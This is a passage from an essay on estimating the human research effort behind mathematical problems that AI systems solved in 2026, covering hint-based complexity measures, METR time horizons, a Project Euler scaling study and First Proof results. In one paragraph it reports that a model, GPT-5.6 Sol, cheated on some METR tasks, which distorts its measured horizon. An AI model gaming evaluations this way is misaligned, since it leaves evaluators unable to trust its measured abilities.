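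Hindsight doesn't affect this bound, because the three weeks had passed before Gowers saw the answer. Those weeks count towards research effort, but they don't set a minimum for the calendar delay, since he might have found the solution the next morning, or a colleague might already have known it. We can infer a little more than this bound if we assume that each week of work has the same chance of success. If he had needed only one week on average, he would have had about a 5% chance of not solving the problem in three weeks, so an average that short would be unlikely.

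Such reports come from a biased selection of problems. Mathematicians are most likely to give an AI the problems they are stuck on, and they have no reason to mention the ones they solved before they thought of asking. Two successes also don't show how often the model failed on Gowers's other problems. The lower bounds would be much more useful if mathematicians recorded the hours they spent on each problem before giving it to a model, and reported every case.

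### How to score an estimate

Litt doubts that human solving time is a good way to think about difficulty, but people will keep quoting such times, and we can at least find out whose estimates are accurate. A distribution is easier to check than a single number such as "three months". For example, an expert might give a problem a 10% chance of a human solution within two years, 20% within five and 50% within twenty, assuming mathematicians have only the tools of 2024. Somebody should record the forecast, with its date and assumptions, before any AI attempts the problem.

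Epoch's survey asks contributors, before a solution exists, how long an expert would need for a 50% chance of solving the problem. The answer gives the median of a distribution but not its spread. If the median is two months and the chance of success stays the same in each month the problem remains unsolved, the expert has a 90% chance of success after about six and a half months. If the whole approach may well be wrong, reaching 90% could take decades. A second question, about the time needed for a 90% chance, would distinguish these cases.

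To check forecasts later, we have to include the problems that remain unsolved. Suppose an expert correctly gives each of 100 problems an even chance of being solved within twenty years, at a constant hazard rate. After five years, humans will have solved about 16 of them. All 16 took less than five years, so anyone who looked only at these would conclude that the expert was far too pessimistic. We should instead compare the share solved by a given date with the share the expert predicted.

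This takes a fair number of problems. If an expert gives 40 problems a 20% chance each, about eight solutions should appear. Two or fewer would be strong evidence that the expert was too optimistic about human progress, because that would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. Five or six would be very little evidence either way.

AI now interrupts such tests by solving some of the problems first, and those are probably not a random selection. The shortest estimates could still be tested. If a contributor thinks the best person would have an even chance of solving a problem within 1–4 weeks, Epoch could pay that person to work on it for four weeks and keep it away from AI until then. Twelve trials would take 48 person-weeks and, if the estimates are right, should produce about six solutions or more. If they produced only one, we would know the estimates were much too short. This would work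 only for new problems, since Epoch already tests leading models on the ones it has published.

### How good are experts at this?

The evidence on mathematicians' forecasts of research time is mostly anecdotal. According to the mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel, David Hilbert predicted in a lecture around 1920 that he would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In Siegel's account, Hilbert also said that the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody there would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental (not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients). The proofs came in the reverse order, with 2^√2 settled within about ten years, Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. People repeat the story because Hilbert was so wrong, and forecasts that were roughly right rarely get retold.

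Litt gives another example in his interview with Epoch AI. When André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves in the 1940s, people expected a proof of the original to follow soon, but it took about eighty years. In January 2026, Litt himself gave a 15% chance of a proof within ten years, and the proof came ten months later. One event can't show that 15% was a bad estimate. Litt had also said that progress in AI had barely changed his forecast, so it was mainly about what humans would do. Now that Alpöge has proved the hypothesis, nobody will find out whether humans would have done so by 2036.

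Forecasts seem to be more accurate when people already know the method. Litt describes computational number theorists who predict the year a problem will be solved by working out how much computing it needs and when computers will be fast enough. He calls these predictions "reasonably accurate". For example, researchers know roughly how hard it is to write a given whole number as a sum of three cubes. Aaronson's estimate of a week or two is only partly like this, because he had not realised that a suitable rational function would exist. But he knew exactly what he had to prove and could have searched the approximation theory literature for helpful results.

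When nobody yet knows a method for solving a problem, even the person who eventually solves it may have no basis for estimating how long it will take. Litt began thinking about one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using a result that other mathematicians had not proved until 2023. In 2016 he could not have known that he would need that result or when someone would prove it. An expert's estimate of two weeks for a step that uses familiar methods therefore deserves considerably more trust than an estimate of twenty years for a conjecture that nobody knows how to attack.

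## Measuring difficulty by the hints an expert would need

An expert who can't say how long a proof would have taken may still be able to say which ideas were missing. Gowers, who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how much help an expert would need to find it. He calls this measure "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts" in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and credits the idea to discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri.

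The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it, but for the results of a million coin tosses there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself.

Gowers replaces the computer with an expert and the program with a hint sequence, the shortest series of clues from which the expert could reconstruct the proof. We can measure the sequence's length in bits. Each bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so a sequence of k bits identifies one of 2^k possibilities.

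### Why the length of the hints is not enough

An expert with unlimited time would not need hints for any proof, because they could try every possible hint. A 10-bit hint, for example, has only 1,024 possibilities. At the other extreme, a long enough hint is the proof itself, which leaves the expert nothing to work out.

Gowers therefore adds the time t that the expert needs once the hints are given, and changes the measure to something like 2^k + t, where 2^k represents the effort of searching for the hints. He points out that this still leaves out the time spent exploring wrong hints, which one could also adjust for.

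That adjustment can change the answer a lot. Suppose an expert could find a proof with a vague hint, a fuller one or a very detailed one. The table gives the total time in working days, using invented numbers.

| Length of hint | Days to finish with the hint | Total if each sequence takes 1 day to test | Total if each takes 20 days | Total if each takes as long as the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
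| 2 bits | 200 | 204 | 280 | 800 |
| 6 bits | 30 | 94 | 1,310 | 1,920 |
| 10 bits | 3 | 1,027 | 20,483 | 3,072 |

The difficulty is the smallest number in a column. If experts can test an idea in a day, the fastest route is to search for the 6-bit hint, and the problem takes 94 days. If each idea takes 20 days to test, they finish sooner by searching for the vague hint and working out the rest themselves.

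The last column corresponds to an older measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. This is the same as the logarithm of 2^k times t. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) uses Levin's measure to define how much information any proof of a statement must contain, for someone who already knows the statement. This definition uses a computer in place of Gowers's expert.

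### The hint book and the cost of surprise

Gowers gives hints a length by imagining a "hint book" that lists general pieces of advice, each with a code. Advice that is often useful gets a short code. The one-digit codes 0 and 1 might stand for "look for a counterexample" and "look for a proof". In an efficient book, advice that helps with one problem in eight would have a 3-bit code, and advice that helps with one problem in 4,000 would have a code of about 12 bits.

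Very surprising advice can still have a short code. Gowers and most others who thought about the unit distance problem believed the conjecture, so "look for a counterexample" carried much more than one bit of information for them.

The standard correction is surprisal. As *Leveraged Learning* (2026) explains, an event to which someone gave probability P carries −log₂ P bits when it happens. A fair coin toss carries exactly one bit. If experts give a 5% chance that a conjecture is false, "look for a counterexample" carries

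−log₂ 0.05 = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits

while "look for a proof" would carry only 0.07 bits, since they were going to do that anyway.

We can also interpret the 4.3 bits in terms of work. Suppose experts divide their time according to their beliefs and spend 5% of it looking for counterexamples. If finding one takes a person-year of searching, they will spend 20 person-years on the problem before they find it, 19 of them trying to prove a false statement.

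We have to estimate the 5% independently of the difficulty we want to explain. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), which is about why some words take longer to read than others, shows that one can turn practically any measure of difficulty into a surprisal by choosing the probabilities to fit. If we decide that a hint must have been surprising because the problem stayed open for 80 years, we can't then use that surprise to explain the 80 years. Nobody seems to have polled geometers about the unit distance conjecture before May 2026, so 5% is a guess.

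### Three hints for the unit distance problem

Gowers tries the measure on the unit distance proof by imagining the hints as parts of an exam question:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded.

Gowers thinks the second hint would get a mathematician well into the proof, because it is natural to try replacing the algebraic structure of Erdős's grid with a richer one. Gowers got the third hint from Sawin because he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory himself. It looks very specific, but an expert who has followed the first two hints is already thinking about number fields, so a more general phrase such as "try a non-uniform version" might cover half of it. An expert who knows the existing theorems needs no hint to use them, and one who doesn't may need only "look it up".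 The whole sequence of hints seems "fairly short" to Gowers, even after the correction for surprise.

He gives no total, but we can see what a short sequence of steps would imply by guessing how often an expert would take each one without a hint.

| Hint | Assumed chance of taking the step unaided | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a counterexample | 5% | 4.3 |
| Generalise the best construction | 25% | 2.0 |
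| Increase the degree and keep the primes bounded | 2% | 5.6 |
| All three | 1 in 4,000 | 12.0 |

Twelve bits is very little information, less than the 16 a computer normally uses to store two letters. But people without the hints would need about 4,000 attempts on average. If each attempt took a day, that would be 16 person-years of work, and if each took five weeks, it would be about 400. So experts can be right that a small hint would have been enough, even though the problem could have taken people a very long time without it.

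The earlier illustration based on Bloom's four conditions has the same structure. The last three conditions had a combined chance of one in 2,000, or 11 bits, which gave an estimate of about 200 person-years. The agreement isn't independent evidence, since both sets of chances are invented.

Hindsight would make the hints look shorter. In Fischhoff's experiments, it roughly doubled the odds people gave. If it did the same to the odds that experts gave each of these three steps, the total would fall from 12 bits to about 9.4, and the number of attempts would fall from 4,000 to about 670.

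Tsimerman effectively had the first two hints during his brief attempt and still didn't find the construction. Sawin doubts that even the third hint would have reduced the rest of the proof to an exercise. The time t was therefore not negligible, and the three hints account for only part of the difficulty.

A different proof might also need a shorter sequence of hints. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* also uses number fields of growing degree, but it gets its unit distances from solutions of u² + v² = 1 inside the number system instead of from the factors of primes, so the part of Sawin's hint about primes would not help an expert find it. This construction refutes only a sharper form of the conjecture, because its exponent still tends to 1. But it shows why a theorem's difficulty depends on the easiest of all its proofs, including ones nobody has found.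 Even for computer programs, *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes, no algorithm can always determine the shortest description. A hint sequence that works gives an upper limit on the complexity, and somebody may always find a shorter one.

### Guth and Katz's proof

Gowers compares the unit distance proof with Guth and Katz's near-solution of the distinct distances problem. He suspects an expert would have needed a considerably longer sequence of hints to find Guth and Katz's argument, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. György Elekes and Micha Sharir had turned the question about distances in the plane into one about lines in three-dimensional space. Guth and Katz then divided that space using the zeros of a polynomial, and used nineteenth-century results about surfaces made of straight lines.

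This is plausible, but Gowers says he is "speculating wildly". He knows combinatorics far better than number theory, so he can see how strange each of Guth and Katz's ideas was, but he had to ask Sawin about the unit distance proof. A number theorist might find the two sequences of hints closer in length.

The comparison also depends on the date. "Try polynomials" would have been a very surprising hint in 2005. In 2008, Dvir's short proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture showed how powerful polynomials could be for this kind of problem, and by 2010 Guth and Katz hardly needed the hint. If experts' chance of trying polynomials rose from one in 500 to one in ten, the information in the hint fell from 9 bits to 3.3. A hint sequence therefore measures how far a solution was from what people knew at a particular time. The right date for estimating counterfactual research time is just before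 the AI solved the problem.

### Which experts, and who writes the hints?

Kolmogorov complexity hardly depends on the choice of computer, at least for long strings, because changing the computer changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) states this result, known as the invariance theorem. The fixed amount is roughly the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other.

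Nothing similar holds for experts. To imitate a number theorist, a geometer would have to spend years learning number theory, and "look it up" is a useful hint only to someone who can understand what they find. Even a fixed difference would matter here, because changing the length of a 12-bit sequence by 10 bits changes the number of attempts by a factor of about 1,000. The measure therefore depends on the expert. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) discusses a different kind of difficulty, arguing from the theory of computation that finding proofs is inherently hard for any person or machine.

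A hint can also hinder an expert. *MathAdv* (2026) gave language models written hints while they tried to prove theorems in Lean. The hints could help general-purpose models but interfere with models specialised in formal proofs, which rely more on learned patterns. A mathematician could similarly abandon a promising method because of a hint about someone else's method.

The person who writes the hints knows the proof and can easily give away more than intended. "Keep the primes bounded" rules out most of the choices that worried Tsimerman, even though it sounds like a small technical remark. Another writer might have split the third hint into two, or left out the second as obvious. In one example from *HintMR* (2026), a small language model given seven hints solved a problem about a game whether a large or a small model had written them, even though the small model's first hint was poor.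 This is only weak evidence that the choice of writer matters little, since it comes from a single problem with a known answer.

### A graded-hint experiment

To turn hints into an estimate of research effort, we need to know how likely experts are to take each step unaided, how long they spend on wrong ideas before giving up, and how long they need to finish once they have the right ones. In words:

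research effort ≈ number of failed attempts × time per failed attempt + time to finish

An experiment could measure all three, provided that it takes place before anyone publishes the proof. Suppose an AI company has a proof it hasn't announced. Someone divides it into three steps and writes hints for the first two. Thirty experts get only the problem, another thirty get the first hint, and a third thirty get both. Everyone works for two weeks with the AI tools of 2024, and the organisers count how many people in each group take the next step, which for the last group means finishing the proof. If 3, 6 and 3 people do so, the chance that an unaided expert would get all the way is about

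3/30 × 6/30 × 3/30 = 1/500

If people who miss a step give up after two weeks, an unaided solution would take a little over 20 person-years of work on average. The experiment itself would use 180 person-weeks, or less than four person-years. Giving all 90 experts the problem without hints would take the same amount of work, but we would probably learn much less, since there would be an 84% chance that none of them solved it.

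With so few successes in each group, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. It is still less uncertain than the estimate in the unit distance example, where the assumed length of an attempt alone changed the answer by a factor of 25.

A few additions would deal with the objections above. Before revealing a hint, the organisers could ask the experts how likely they think it is to be right, which would measure its surprisal directly. They could give some experts plausible but wrong hints, after warning everyone that this might happen, and record how long the experts take to abandon them. Two people could write the hints separately. The organisers should also mix in problems that nobody has solved, because knowing that a solution exists is itself a hint.

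Recruitment is harder to fix, because few areas of mathematics could spare 90 experts for two weeks. The organisers would also have to choose people who might really have worked on the problem, rather than people whose skills match the proof. The result would still estimate how much research effort the problem needed, not how long it would have remained unsolved.

### Trials with machines

No one appears to have published a trial that gave graded hints for a newly solved research problem to mathematicians who hadn't seen the proof. The nearest work since May 2026 uses machines. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) proposes a version of Kolmogorov complexity relative to a language model, which puts the model in the expert's place. This is more practical because a model can attempt the same problem many times with different hints and no memory of earlier ones, which a human can't do. But the results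 would measure how hard a proof is for that model rather than for a human expert.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* tried a simple form of this with a small automated prover and a sample of about 8,500 theorems. It measured how much easier each theorem became when the prover received up to three of the lemmas from the real proof. The gain added little information beyond the size of the proof. For research problems, proof size probably can't replace hints, because some short proofs, like Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, took decades to find.

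Another approach is to score the steps of a finished proof. Das and Banerjee (2026) did this in *Proof Perplexity* for a proof by Claude that more than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. (The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros do, apart from some well-understood ones.) For each of 2,399 steps in the Lean code, they estimated how much of the step an automated prover could rebuild from Mathlib and how closely the step resembled what Mathlib contains. They converted the lower of the two scores into a surprisal.

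The method rated 2,032 of the steps, or 85%, as highly surprising. These included the inequality that Anthropic's report called the main new idea, but a method that flags 85% of steps would probably have flagged it anyway. They also included an inequality that John von Neumann proved in 1937, which got the highest possible score because nobody had yet added it to Mathlib. An expert in linear algebra would know it and need no hint. Das and Banerjee accept this limitation and say their score measures what one can't recover from the library, not how many new ideas a proof contains.

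### Gowers's forecast

Gowers didn't expect short hint sequences to explain AI's successes for long. In May he bet that progress in AI mathematics would not level off soon. He predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to "explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

Experts were still explaining results this way in August, after OpenAI's Astra had solved ten open problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) describes a common reaction in which people are amazed at first, then look more closely and decide that a suitable expert could have found the approach quite easily with the "right small hint". One of the ten results was a lower bound in Ramsey theory that Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see in his lifetime.

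Gowers suggested that humans might keep an advantage for a while on problems that require many correct choices in a row. If a proof takes six steps with ten options at each, there are a million possible routes, and specifying the right one takes about 20 bits. A mathematician whose judgement rules out eight of the ten options at every step has only 64 routes left, or 6 bits. Gowers calls this judgement a "nose". He thought AI models didn't quite have it yet, but expected them to acquire it, probably soon.

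Gowers's test for that is a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a certain finite space with no three in a line. The proof is only a few pages long, but it was unlike anything he had thought of trying. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that when an AI produces such a proof, people will argue about whether the method was already in its training data.

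A small hint would hardly make the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis easy for an expert to produce. Even an expert who knew every idea in advance and wrote ten pages a day would need about 100 years to write out its 250,000 or more pages, so t alone is enormous in Gowers's formula. The theorem could still have low complexity if someone finds a much shorter proof, but nobody has yet.

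## Extrapolating from tasks with recorded human times

Nobody timed mathematicians on the problems that AI solved in 2026, but researchers have timed people on hundreds of easier tasks. If the time a task takes people is a good guide to whether AI can do it, we might extend the relationship to problems that no human has solved. The method is to time skilled people on a range of tasks, have an AI attempt the same tasks, fit a curve relating the two sets of results, and read off the human time that corresponds to what the AI can do.

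### METR's time horizons

The best-known example comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take people two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than people do.

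METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, for example, its length is 4 hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead. The AI then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

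chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2.

OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and GPT-5 had one of about 137 minutes. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the longest horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and may have doubled every four months in 2024.

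METR is now running out of tasks that are long enough. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The report also describes METR's attempt in June to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

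The tasks are also unlike most real work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR thinks its human times are probably too long for people who already know the project, since its contractors start with little context. It found that horizons grew similarly in other fields, but expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. We therefore can't assume that a horizon measured on software also holds for mathematics.

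### Why unsolved problems don't fit on the curve

METR averages only successful times, and for an open problem there aren't any.

Another difficulty is that the curve predicts the AI's chance of success from human time, whereas we need to estimate human time from the AI's success. Suppose an AI solves 30% of problems that take people a day and 1% of those that take a month. If we give it 100 of the shorter problems and 3,000 of the longer ones, it will solve about 30 of each. A problem it has solved is then equally likely to be a day's work or a month's. To estimate how long a solved problem would have taken people, we therefore need to know the mix of problems the AI attempted as well as its horizon.

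Task length as METR defines it also differs from research effort. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. The 4,000 one-day attempts in the earlier illustration for the unit distance problem add up to 16 person-years of research effort, but by METR's definition they look more like a one-day task. So an AI with a horizon of a few days could, by making many attempts, solve a problem that would have taken people decades of work.

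### The Project Euler study

Project Euler is a website of computational mathematics problems, each with a single number as its answer. It records how long after a problem's publication each registered user submits the correct answer. Holmes and Schmitt (2026) used these times in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* to test a proposal Gowers made at a workshop in September 2025. Gowers suggested that machines may be faster than mathematicians on small problems, but that the time they need grows much more rapidly as proofs get longer.

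Holmes and Schmitt turned this into a power law:

machine time = a × (human time)^b

If b is above 1, the machine's effort grows faster than the human's, as Gowers proposed, and if b is below 1, it grows more slowly.

Their data cover 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026, with 3,840 attempts by 26 AI configurations, 25 of which they analysed. They measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times. They measured machine time in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model generates, because running times depend on the provider's computers. They divided all the tokens a model generated on a problem, including those in failed attempts, by its number of successes. Including failed attempts matters because the median one used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful attempt. They fitted the power law only to problems that the model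 solved at least half the time.

The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations, including the strongest models:

| Model | b | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.36–0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.49–0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.59–0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61–1.03 |

GPT-5.4 uses only about 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that takes people ten times as long. Its fitted line gives roughly 59,000 tokens for a one-hour problem and 260,000 for a ten-hour one. In all five configurations with b above 1, the model ran inside a program that made it retry or break the problem into parts. Holmes and Schmitt take this as a weak sign that longer searches scale worse, though they had few problems for each configuration.

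They also fitted METR's curve and got 50% horizons of 2.6 to 4.3 hours for the three best models. The longest horizon had doubled about every 75 days over the previous year.

### What could make b look too low

The human times are the weakest part of the data, because Project Euler measures them from when a problem is published, not from when someone starts work on it. Using only the five fastest people reduces this error but selects unusually quick solvers. The number of people used has little effect on b. For GPT-5.4, going from the single fastest person to the fastest fifty lowers b from 0.67 to 0.47, but it raises the model's 50% horizon from 2.7 hours to 107 hours. Some of the fastest people may also have used AI, especially on the newer problems.

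People could keep submitting guesses until the site accepted one, while most of the models had to give one final answer. Token counts also aren't fully comparable between companies. Because Holmes and Schmitt left out problems that a model usually failed, b applies only to problems the model can already solve. If they include problems that GPT-5.4 solved only a quarter of the time, b rises to 0.75.

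They suggest several reasons why b might be low even if the models are no better at mathematical search. One is that much of the work on a Project Euler problem is programming, which AI does quickly. A person might spend 30 minutes thinking and two hours programming, while a model spends 45 minutes thinking and 15 minutes programming. The model is faster overall, even though it is slower at the mathematics.

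Models may also use more tokens than necessary on easy problems. Suppose a model always uses 50,000 tokens to check its answer, plus 50,000 tokens of reasoning for each hour a person would need. It uses 100,000 tokens on a one-hour problem and 550,000 on a ten-hour problem. The total grows by a factor of 5.5, so b appears to be 0.74, even though the number of reasoning tokens grows in proportion to human time.

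In June, Holmes and Schmitt saw a tension between these results and AI's failure to "visibly accelerate research-level discovery". OpenAI had disproved the unit distance conjecture a month earlier, and later results have clearly made the remark out of date. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called Astra's ten solutions in August "big news" and rated them above the unit distance counterexample. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems in its October release as fully solved, and that only 21% of the results were counterexamples. These successes don't confirm that b is below 1 for research problems, because they come from newer models and nobody has human times for the problems.

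### How small errors grow from hours to years

Only three or four of the 50 Project Euler problems took people longer than the best models' horizons, so the data say little about anything beyond several hours. OpenAI's October results show what happens if we extend the line anyway. Leech and his co-authors estimate, very roughly, that each result used between 1 and 20 million tokens. Twenty million is about 340 times what GPT-5.4 needed for a one-hour problem. If the same line applied, we could turn the formula round to get

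human time = 340^(1/b) hours

The table does this for several values of b, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. For comparison, it includes a problem that needs only three times the tokens of a one-hour problem.

| b | Human time at 3 times the tokens | Human time at 340 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 9.4 hours | 73 years |
| 0.60 | 6.2 hours | 8.3 years |
| 0.644 | 5.5 hours | 4.3 years |
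| 0.70 | 4.8 hours | 2.1 years |
| 0.80 | 4.0 hours | 9 months |

The first and last rows are the ends of the 90% interval for GPT-5.4. Their estimates differ by a factor of 2.4 for the shorter problem and about 100 for the longer one. Even raising b from 0.60 to 0.70 cuts the estimate from 8.3 years to 2.1. With the lower token estimate of 1 million, the central value of b gives only about two weeks.

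Inverting the formula to predict human time from tokens adds another error. Holmes and Schmitt fitted the line that best predicts tokens from human time. For the reverse prediction, we would normally fit the line the other way, which gives a different result because the points scatter widely. From their reported figures, the exponent would be about 0.84 instead of 1.55 (1/0.644). At 340 times the tokens, the estimated human time falls from 4.3 years to a little over three weeks.

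None of these is a serious estimate for OpenAI's theorems, because OpenAI used a different model and a proof is not a numerical answer. Even without those differences, the method couldn't distinguish weeks of work from decades.

Success rates are no easier to extend. Besides METR's logistic curve, Holmes and Schmitt tried an exponential one, in which every extra hour of human time carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. For GPT-5.4, the chance of success halves about every four hours. The two curves agree closely within the data and then separate:

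| Human time | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 71% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 26% |
| 40 hours (a week) | 6% | 0.1% |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 1.3% | about 1 in 700 billion |

The hypergraph problem provides a rough check on this extrapolation. GPT-5.4 solved it in two of four attempts, although Brian had estimated that an expert would need 1–3 months. That result would be very unlikely under either curve. Brian's estimate could be too long, or success on Project Euler may be a poor guide to success on research problems.

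### First Proof

To avoid such a long extrapolation, we need problems that took people weeks or months and that AI can't look up. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has collected some from mathematicians' own research. Each has a human proof that was unpublished when AI systems attempted the problem. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten in February, with the answers posted in encrypted form.

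People had a week to try any AI system they liked on these questions. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that OpenAI's model appeared to solve five and Google's six, and that together they solved as many as eight, at least partially. The organisers did not formally grade the answers or check how much people had helped the AI. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that it used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts at some problems.

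*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch, for which the organisers ran four systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Two or three expert referees graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. The organisers passed answers that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best system was ProofCouncil, a program built by academics that calls several commercial models. Six of its answers passed, and it gave no answer to another problem because of a server error. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own had five passing answers, at a total cost of $117.

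The third batch followed in October, with five systems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine problems right for $1,888 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven right for $36. The other three systems solved four, three and none, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| Batch | Longest human proof allowed | Solved by the best system | Solved by at least one system |
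|---|---|---|---|
| First, February 2026 | 5 pages | about 6 of 10 | up to 8 of 10 |
| Second, June 2026 | 8 pages | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Third, October 2026 | 12 pages | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The batches contain different problems and had different rules, so the table can't give a precise rate of progress.

Some contributors did record how long their solutions took. For the second batch, the organisers asked each of them to write a statement before testing that included an estimate of difficulty, for example the time the solution had taken. Seven of the ten statements mention a time:

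| Problem | Human time, as the contributors describe it | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | about 3–4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | about two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Computability theory | several days, but not weeks | 3 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
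| Lattice theory | 4–5 months, with two people | 2 of 3 |
| Möbius bands | about four years, on and off, for the original conjecture | 3 of 4 |

The numbers on the right don't fall steadily, as they would if human time predicted AI success well. But seven problems are too few to rule out a relationship, and the times are not all of the same kind. The one for von Neumann algebras is a guess at a student's time, and the one for metric geometry is a recollection of work from years earlier. The organisers had also tried all the candidate problems on less powerful AI systems, which solved some of them but none of the final ten. The final ten therefore probably exclude some problems that were quick for both people and machines, which would hide part of any relationship.

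The Möbius band problem shows how much a human time depends on what the person already knows. Richard Schwartz spent about four years, on and off, on the original question, which asks how short a paper strip of a given width can be and still be joined into a Möbius band. For First Proof he wrote a variant that nobody could answer just by citing his published theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve the variant fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't might work on it for years. The successful AI systems adapted his proof, so the shorter time is the fairer comparison. Similarly, one referee thought an expert who knew certain papers well could solve the computability problem in a few hours instead of several days.

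### Is time a good measure of difficulty?

Litt told Epoch AI in January that human solving time is "not a great way to think about difficulty". He gave the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that gives high school students about an hour and a half per problem. He said professional mathematicians would take longer than the students on many of these problems, because they are less motivated to hurry and are used to trying everything. The students have also practised the limited set of techniques that contest problems need.

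The best reply is that the quantity we want to estimate is itself a time. If professors would have worked on a problem, we want to know how long they would have taken, even if a well-trained teenager could have been faster. Litt's example shows why a baseline should specify whose time it measures. Time can also predict AI success well on average. When Holmes and Schmitt sorted the Project Euler problems by human time and divided them into six groups, the exponential curve matched GPT-5.4's average success in each group almost perfectly. Litt himself used time as a rough measure in the same interview, when he said that models could not do any task that takes a human six months.

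The reply is much weaker for single problems. Even on METR's tasks, human time leaves much of the variation in AI success unexplained. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Two problems from First Proof's second batch show how much a problem's difficulty can differ between humans and AI. One, contributed by Larry Guth of MIT, is a metric geometry problem about how much a map between two four-dimensional boxes must stretch areas. Guth spent a third of his working time on it for two weeks, which amounts to three or four full days. All four AI systems failed to solve it. ProofCouncil spent $951 and made some progress but missed the most novel idea, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem that doesn't exist.

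Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy contributed the lattice problem, which arose from their work on a conjecture in topology. They describe a serious effort by both of them over 4–5 months. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it in a single run that cost $11, and all three referees found the proof correct. If Greene and McCoy worked full time, they spent roughly fifty times as long as Guth. Some of that time went into the wider conjecture, and they surely had other work. But even if only a tenth of the 4–5 months counts, the lattice problem took about five times as long as Guth's problem, which no AI system solved.

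Ranking these two problems by human time from GPT-5.5 Pro's results would therefore put them in the wrong order. Tao's contrast between climbing and jumping, reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), may help explain why. He likens human experts to mountain climbers who patiently scout the terrain. An AI that knows the right literature may reach in one jump a proof that takes experts months, but it may miss a proof that experts find quickly if that proof needs an idea nobody has described.

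First Proof plans another batch for January 2027, and contributors could make it more useful by logging their hours as they work, including time spent on failed ideas. A few dozen such records would show whether AI's success falls with human time as regularly over weeks and months as it does over hours. The records would still cover only problems that people had solved, with proofs of about a dozen pages, so they would be a doubtful guide to a conjecture that everyone has failed to settle for eighty years.

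## Comparing with human progress on similar problems

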